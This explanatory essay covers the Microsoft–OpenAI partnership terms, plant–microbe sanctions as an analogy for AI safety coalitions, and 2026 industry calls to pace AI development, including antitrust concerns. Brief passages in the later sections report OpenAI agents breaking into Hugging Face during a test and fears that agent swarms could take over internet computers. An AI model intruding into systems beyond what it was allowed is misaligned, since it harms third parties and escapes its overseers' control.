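The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) said it would make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and license some of its technology to cover its costs. Microsoft (2019) added that the two would build new supercomputing technology together in Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

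The table gives the main terms the companies announced. An API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Agreement | Exclusivity | Microsoft's rights to models | Revenue sharing | Freedom to compete | AGI clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is OpenAI's only cloud provider | Preferred partner for selling some technology | None announced | None announced | Licences cover only "pre-AGI" technology |
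| January 2023 | Azure runs all of OpenAI's research, products and API | Uses models in its products and sells access to them | None announced | Each may sell the technology independently | AGI stays outside the licence, and OpenAI's board decides when it exists |
| January 2025 | API stays on Azure, with first refusal for Microsoft on new computing capacity | Models and infrastructure, through 2030 | Payments in both directions | OpenAI may build more capacity, mainly for research and training | No change announced |
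| October 2025 | API stays on Azure until AGI, but first refusal ends | Exclusive until AGI, with access to models and products through 2032 | Continues until experts verify AGI | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others | An expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may use any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap | OpenAI may license its models to others | Payments no longer depend on technical progress |

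The 2023 agreement made the two companies competitors as well as partners. Microsoft (2023) said that each could "independently commercialize" the technology, and Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products. A business could buy access to the same models from either company. But OpenAI had to run everything on Azure (OpenAI, 2023), so Microsoft was paid as its supplier even when a customer bought from OpenAI.

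OpenAI soon needed more computing power. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would take part in Stargate, OpenAI's large data-centre project, and gave up its exclusive claim to supply new capacity. In return it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also said that each company gained from wider use of the models because they shared revenue in both directions.

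The October 2025 agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's holding at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of the company. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. This was a danger to OpenAI, since Microsoft could use OpenAI's own technology to overtake it. To reduce the danger, the contract capped the computing power Microsoft could use for any model it developed with that technology until OpenAI declared AGI, but the cap was far above what the leading models of the time had needed.

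### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The AGI clause was the sharpest source of conflict in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. It excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI's greatest success could be a loss for Microsoft. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's statement that its own board would decide when it had built such a system.

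OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and it could do so without anyone else's agreement. Microsoft reportedly worried that it would (Fortune, 2025).

Under the undisclosed terms of their 2023 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes this report, by The Information, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

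A profit test is easier to apply than a test of intelligence, and it would have protected Microsoft from a declaration made before OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft. But it doesn't measure intelligence, because a system might outperform people at most work and still earn too little to pass, for example if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

The Decoder describes the AGI clause as a major sticking point in the talks that led to the October 2025 agreement. The companies settled it partly by appointing an independent panel to check any declaration of AGI, but mostly by reducing what a declaration would change. Microsoft would keep its access to models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It could also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods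 before 2030, when that access would otherwise end.

These terms came under strain within months. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, through Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but did not go to court.

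On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft that their partnership had not changed. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, the definition of AGI was the same, and Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without memory of earlier ones. The Amazon deal used a gap in the existing controls, as do the moths that lay their eggs after the flowers have dropped, but OpenAI was not cheating, since OpenAI and Microsoft both said their agreement had always allowed such partnerships.

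Two months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had changed the terms. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison and Foley both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. They are right about the payments, but the April announcement does not mention the confidential research methods, so the panel's verdict may still matter for those.

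*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published in July, almost certainly repeats news from April, although it reports that the companies had revised their partnership "again". Every term it lists matches April's, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030, and it cites no new agreement. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, mentions only the extensions of October 2025 and April 2026.

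### More trade on looser terms

Microsoft's income from OpenAI was rising while it was giving up its exclusive rights. 杨, in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 per cent of its $331.8 billion total. In the next quarter alone, it recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, or about 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than its Xbox business brought in.

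Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more than the company as a whole does. 杨 cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft's AI revenue for the year was about $34 billion, which would make OpenAI the source of about 70 per cent of it. OpenAI also accounted for 45 per cent, or about $281 billion, of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil in early 2026.

The $24.1 billion combines OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft, mainly of computing power, with its revenue-share payments, and Microsoft has not published the split. The two kinds of income give Microsoft different interests. Microsoft loses the payments for computing power if OpenAI moves its work to another cloud, but it receives the revenue share wherever OpenAI makes its sales, even when the customer uses Amazon.

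Partners can trade more with each other while becoming more independent. OpenAI is buying more from Microsoft because it needs more computing power from all its suppliers, and it has also signed large contracts with Microsoft's competitors.

### Which conflicts did the partners remove?

One-parent inheritance removed most of the competition between mitochondrial lineages in a plant but created the conflict over pollen. Restorer genes only suppress that conflict, and it returns when a sterility gene and its restorer end up in different plants.

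Microsoft and OpenAI have removed almost all of their conflict over AGI, and any dispute over whether OpenAI may sell through Amazon, by loosening their ties. OpenAI can no longer end its payments by declaring AGI, and Microsoft no longer has an exclusive right that such sales could infringe. Major transitions instead remove conflict by tying the partners more closely together.

In some conflicts, the companies also compensate the side that gives something up, which genes cannot do. A restorer gene deprives the mitochondrion of the extra seeds it would have gained, without compensation. Microsoft, however, received shares, cloud orders and a percentage of OpenAI's revenue during the years when it gave up control.

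Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI pays Microsoft 10 per cent of its revenue, and a customer who was spending $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure starts buying them through Amazon. Microsoft loses the $100 sale but receives $10 from OpenAI. The payment offsets part of the loss, but Microsoft would still rather have kept the customer. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, Microsoft gains nothing from the Amazon sale except any increase in the value of its OpenAI shares.

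The April agreement also ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. The simpler terms give the companies less to argue about, but OpenAI no longer receives a percentage when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so it has a little more reason to compete for those customers itself.

Microsoft and OpenAI still compete for customers, and no contract has removed this conflict because each company can grow without the other. Microsoft has added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot, its AI assistant, and is developing its own models. OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google. Foley quotes two analysts on the April agreement. David Berry thinks both companies benefit from relying less on a single partner, while Wes Miller calls the agreement an acknowledgement that neither company clearly leads any more. Miller also expects it to ease regulators' concerns about customers becoming locked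 in to Microsoft.

If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose its largest AI customer and much of the value of its shares, but it could rent the empty data centres to another developer. By contrast, a mitochondrial gene that disables pollen cannot move to a different plant when its own stops making seeds.

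## Can choosing partners and punishing cheats hold a safety coalition together?

Microsoft and OpenAI can each leave the other, and so can many unrelated partners in nature. A bean plant collects its root bacteria from the soil and does not pass them to its seeds, so the bacteria gain little from the plant's offspring. We might therefore expect a strain that took food and gave nothing back to spread. The plant could defend itself by admitting only good cooperators (partner choice) or by withholding food from bacteria that cheat once inside (sanctions). West and colleagues expect sanctions to keep cooperation high even when the bacteria in one plant are unrelated to each other. Rival AI developers have no kinship to restrain them either, so sanctions are worth looking for in their safety coalitions.

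### Soybeans, peas and their bacteria

The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in nodules, which are small swellings on the roots. Like the nitroplast, they convert nitrogen gas for their host, a process called fixing nitrogen, and receive carbon compounds in exchange. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy that a cheat could use for its own reproduction.

Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, made cooperative bacteria behave like cheats without altering them. They replaced the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. The half-root tests are especially useful because, when a whole plant lacks nitrogen, its bacteria might suffer simply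 because the plant grows badly. The plants may have penalized unproductive nodules by restricting their oxygen supply.

The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes it as unclear whether plants actively penalise poor nodules. Newer evidence suggests that some do. In the 2025 study *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, researchers treated some plants with argon and gave others mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. Both groups of plants changed how they supplied carbon to the nodules and activated some of their defences.

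Plants seem to be worse at screening bacteria before they enter than at punishing them afterwards. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* tested pea plants with two strains that differed only in whether they could fix nitrogen. The plants let both in and penalised the non-fixing strain only after its nodules had formed. A bacterium does little for the plant before then, so the plant has almost nothing to judge it by.

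How peas treat a strain of bacteria also depends on which other strains are available. Westhoek and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional sanctioning in a legume–Rhizobium mutualism*, tested a strain that fixed some nitrogen, but less than the best strain. The plants supported it when the only alternative fixed none, and cut its carbon supply when they also had the best strain. According to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026), peas apply these sanctions to whole nodules, not single cells, so a cheat could escape them by sharing a nodule with productive bacteria. This seldom happens, because a single bacterium's descendants usually fill each nodule.

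A penalty of one half is large, but how well it deters cheating depends on how often the plant detects a cheat. Suppose cheating would multiply a strain's offspring by 1 + *g*, and the plant detects a cheat with probability *p* and then halves its offspring. Cheating does not pay if

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *p*/2) < 1

If the plant detects every cheat, the penalty deters any strain that would gain less than 100 per cent by cheating. The limit falls to 33 per cent if the plant detects half of the cheats, and to about 5 per cent if it detects one in ten.

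### Rewards in both directions

Most land plants also trade with mycorrhizal fungi, which bring them phosphorus from the soil in exchange for carbon. In *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, Kiers and colleagues (2011) grew plants with several fungi at once and used a carbon isotope to trace where the plants' carbon went. More of it reached the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. They then grew roots and fungi in divided dishes and varied what each had to offer. Each partner could reward the other, with roots sending more carbon to fungi that had more phosphorus and fungi sending more phosphorus to roots that had more sugar.

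Plants and fungi may be able to trade without identifying cheats. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (2026) used robotic imaging to follow growing fungal networks, and estimated that fungi received carbon in proportion to the phosphorus they delivered, at the same rate for every strain grown with the same host. At a fixed rate, a fungus that delivers less phosphorus automatically receives less carbon.

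Other results fit the idea of rewards less well. *Digging Deeper* describes an experiment with pines in which root tips containing more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungi. The plant may send carbon wherever it finds nitrogen. That would still favour fungi that supply more nitrogen, but only if the nitrogen in the root tips came from them. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* (2025) contrasts the market view with the "surplus carbon" hypothesis, under which plants give away carbon they cannot use, so the carbon is hardly a reward.

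*Mycorrhizal networks* (Walder and colleagues, 2012) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with reciprocal rewards. The researchers connected flax and sorghum plants through a shared fungus. The flax contributed little carbon but received up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus the network supplied. The sorghum contributed far more carbon and got little back, although its growth barely suffered.

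### How common are cheats?

Sanctions matter less if cheats are rare. Friesen (2012), in *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis*, reviewed 80 mutations in rhizobia and found that 19 harmed both partners and none helped the bacteria at the plant's expense. Strains that fix little nitrogen are common enough in some farm soils to reduce yields, but many may be defective rather than cheating. Westhoek and colleagues note that mediocre strains are common in the field but strains that fix no nitrogen are rare.

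Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model*, question whether cheating is always a threat. In their model, the partnership can be stable without partner choice because each partner's success affects the other's.

However, cheats might be rare because sanctions work. Weese and colleagues (2015) collected rhizobia from clover plots fertilised with nitrogen for 22 years, where the plants needed their bacterial partners less. Plants grown with these bacteria produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass than plants grown with bacteria from unfertilised plots. Cooperation had declined where plants had another source of nitrogen, so something about the plants' need for rhizobia had probably been sustaining it. The experiment does not establish that sanctions were responsible.

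### What makes sanctions work

These experiments suggest four conditions:

- the punisher can observe what each partner does;
- it can cheaply withhold something the partner needs;
- it has other partners to turn to;
- it gains from punishing straight away.

A plant that stops feeding a bad nodule meets the last condition because it saves carbon immediately. A benefit only to later generations would not be enough, as is also true for hosts that keep their symbionts clonal.

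The third condition needs care, because an alternative to the whole relationship can end it. Access to other fungi helps a plant bargain, but its own supply of phosphorus gives it a reason to stop trading. In the model in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, a plant that can take up more phosphorus for itself sends its fungi less carbon. The fungi then send less phosphorus, so the plant relies on them even less, and trade can eventually collapse.

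Even effective sanctions may not produce a merger. West and colleagues judge that sanctions can favour cooperation between species but may not suppress competition enough for a major transition. Legumes and rhizobia fit this view, since the bacteria are still separate organisms that compete for places in the next plant. AI companies that successfully punished cheats would likewise remain competitors.

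### Three safety coalitions

These biologists do not discuss AI companies, so applying their conditions to safety coalitions is only an analogy. Three coalitions differ enough to make the test useful. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that companies made around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris Call is a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026.

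| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (in 2025) | 20 by early 2025, including xAI and China's Zhipu | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Main promise | Share warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Publish a safety framework, and do not build or release a model whose risks exceed its limits | Disclose known risks, build in ways to shut models down and share alerts |
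| What members have that outsiders lack | Confidential warnings | A public sign of good intentions | A public sign of good intentions |

**Can members see who is cheating?** One part of the Seoul commitments is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Companies had until February 2025 to publish, and in March METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 frameworks. But each company set its own limits, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it follows them for unreleased models.

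Developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds verification to that list, but neither version explains how verification would work. Cheating is hardest to detect in the Forum, because a member that withholds a warning looks the same as one that has nothing to report.

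**Is there anything to withhold?** The Frontier Model Forum has the most to withhold. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum could stop sending these to a member with almost no loss to itself.

But losing the benefits of membership would probably not stop a company from racing. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a company whose rival holds back scores 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The threat of expulsion deters it only if membership is worth more than 2 points. If the others detect racing only half the time, membership must be worth more than 4 points, which is more than the 3 the company earns when both hold back. Shared warnings are unlikely to be worth that much to a frontier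 developer.

The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This is sensible, because a flaw in an outsider's model can hurt the public too, but it gives companies less reason to value membership. The Paris Call has the same problem, because its signatories plan to put evaluation methods and results in a repository that anyone can use.

**Are there other partners?** A plant has many nodules and can lose one. But a safety coalition that expelled one of the few leading developers would lose influence over a company whose restraint it most needs. The Paris Call already has this weakness. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the call sets no shared limits on risk.

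**Does the punisher benefit immediately?** If the Forum expelled a member, it would lose that member's warnings. A group of competitors that cut off a rival might also face an antitrust claim. A single company can benefit immediately from exposing a rival's carelessness because it may win the rival's customers, but this incentive also encourages exaggerated accusations.

The Forum practises partner choice. Applicants must show that they can build or deploy frontier models and are committed to safety. Before joining, Amazon and Meta had to show a record of building safety measures into development. The pea experiments suggest that choosing partners is a weaker defence than punishing cheats when the behaviour that matters comes after the choice. The Forum has not publicly announced expelling any member.

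No one seems to have been expelled from the Paris Call either. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on Canada's list of ten companies but not on the Dutch government's list of nine. Neither government explains the difference, and Canada notes on its page that the list was still being updated. The number of states rose from six to nine between the two lists.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also punish cheats by withdrawing its own restraint. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models were about to become more dangerous than its protections could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether such promises were ever meant to hold regardless of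 what rivals did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to aim for the stricter measures where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

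Other developers have made their promises conditional too. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

In the two-laboratory example, suppose both laboratories promise to hold back for as long as the other does, but one races in secret. If its rival finds out before the cheat has gained its lead, both race and each scores 1. Otherwise, the cheat scores 5. If the probability of discovery in time is *d*, the cheat scores 5 − 4*d* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. The promise therefore holds only if *d* is above 1/2, so each laboratory must expect to catch a cheat in time more often than not.

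Anthropic's reason for changing its policy is strong if its rivals would have ignored a pause. But if every developer waits until it is confident about the others, all of them can race without breaking a promise. Developers need evidence to become confident, and the existing coalitions mostly don't provide it. A developer that punishes a cheat by racing again also adds to the danger for everyone, whereas a plant can starve one nodule and go on feeding the rest.

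### An open statement against Anthropic

Critics can punish a company by damaging its reputation. On 18 November 2026, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite the company's own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers' charges include Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitments in February.

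The signatories include people who rarely agree about AI, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who works on the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it developed faster. *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But the day after the statement appeared, Anthropic went ahead with the largest stock market listing on record and raised more than $81 billion.

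The statement may still have had an effect, since Anthropic might have raised more without it, and staff or customers may respond more slowly than investors. But most signatories are academics, authors and campaigners rather than large customers or suppliers, so they had little to withhold from Anthropic.

The statement's choice of target may matter more than its immediate effect. It says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as focused on safety. Punishing false claims is useful because it discourages empty safety pledges. But critics cannot accuse a company of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. If they punish only the gap between words and actions, developers can protect themselves by promising less. Plants sanction nodules according to how much nitrogen they supply, which leaves no similar way to avoid punishment.

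### Who could act as the plant?

No member of the coalitions both controls something all the others need and gains by withholding it from cheats. Outsiders might be able to fill that role.

**Cloud and chip suppliers** can withhold the computing power that every developer needs. A busy foundry can afford to drop a customer, but it can't see how developers train or test their models. A cloud company sees more of a developer's activity, but may not be able to tell whether the developer's models are safe. It would also lose revenue by cutting the developer off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, so cutting it off would hurt their investments as well.

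**Insurers** meet the fourth condition better, because an insurer that charges a careless developer more protects itself immediately. They could also demand audits before covering a company. But they have few past losses to base prices on, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies. A general exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives companies no reason to be careful.

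Business customers can switch developers fairly easily, and they benefit straight away from leaving one whose models leak data or make costly mistakes. They have much less reason to leave over dangers that fall mainly on other people, especially if the riskier model is also the most capable.

Governments can demand information that rivals would never give one another, and a company cannot easily give up access to a large country's market. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports two American examples from October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and a federal task force ordered work on a system for reporting AI incidents.

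Government backing could also strengthen an industry body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies' proposed body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority can fine or expel its members, and expelled firms generally lose their business with the public because the law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong. The three developers plan to start their body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a law or major customers required membership, a developer could leave and keep selling its models.

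Legal penalties must also be large enough to deter cheating. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows the state to fine them for violating them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for Anthropic or OpenAI, since each earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

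## What came of the rival AI companies' 2026 calls to slow down?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months, but none did. In 2026 some of the laboratories' leaders were calling for slower development. By early December, Anthropic had delayed its next model and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors, but no rivals had announced an agreement to slow down together.

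### A conditional offer and a petition

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner".

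*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's offer to pause. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check that the others had stopped, and agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. As in its revised safety policy, Anthropic made its restraint conditional on its rivals'. Nobody had a way to check whether rivals had stopped, so the offer did not yet require Anthropic to do anything.

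On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. The next call to slow down came a week later, when staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two of his co-founders among the first signatories. The total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

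The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but it did not call for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". An employee could therefore sign the petition and still think that development in 2026 was going at the right speed.

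### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, starting immediately, both because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

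In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

His plan had three steps:

- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's;
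- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

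Altman replied the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but gave no date. Parekh recounts that Musk and Hassabis expressed support within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Reports of Musk's and Hassabis's replies describe agreement with the plan, but no commitment by their own companies.

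None of these replies limited how fast a company could improve its models. OpenAI made one costly choice in this period, when it said it would not list on the stock market that year while it continued its safety work. That may have reduced investor pressure to release new products quickly, but private companies can still race to develop better models.

### Talks among three rivals

On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which means the talks began before Amodei's essay appeared. Lehane compared them to cooperation among airlines, which share safety information while competing for passengers. He did not mention any limit on the pace of development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did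 not immediately comment.

Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, but Lehane saw no need for one. Both could be right, because warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing with it to delay a product.

### Why American law distrusts a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

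Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in March, but agree to wait until September. Their customers pay the same subscription for six more months of the older models, and neither company loses customers to the other by waiting. A court could see this as equivalent to two oil companies agreeing to pump less oil.

Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. He draws on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. The table compares three versions of this scheme with a pause required by law.

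| Arrangement | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The developers sign an agreement with one another | Their promises to rivals | High, and a court might find it illegal *per se* |
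| Congress requires a pause | The law | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for cheating would make a pact reliable, but they would also create legal danger by helping to prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

Safety is a doubtful defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. AI developers could reply that the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought their products. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored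 pause that begins only after a failed test. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' losses.

New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law, could reduce this risk by describing when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but state attorneys general and private customers could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could go further. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and the theft of data by Chinese companies. As reported, the bill protects information sharing, so it would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down.

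### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order stopping the alleged conduct (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

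The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It describes Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptances, and calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

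The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they do not need to, because good motives are no defense if an agreement to limit output is illegal *per se*. Subscribers also have a real interest at stake, since competition is a large part of why their models keep improving.

The case is weak on whether the companies agreed to anything. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict what OpenAI sells. His statement that the industry needs to pace itself could simply be an opinion he shares with Amodei. A company trying to obey the law could equally request a waiver. The private talks might matter more to the case than the public posts, but the complaint contains no internal documents or minutes showing what the companies discussed.

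### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics worried that the rules the companies wanted would lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that they wanted barriers to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports both remarks.

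Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

This last objection is serious. If every developer slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead and have longer to profit from its best model before a rival overtook it. An antitrust exemption might also let the largest companies discuss much more than safety.

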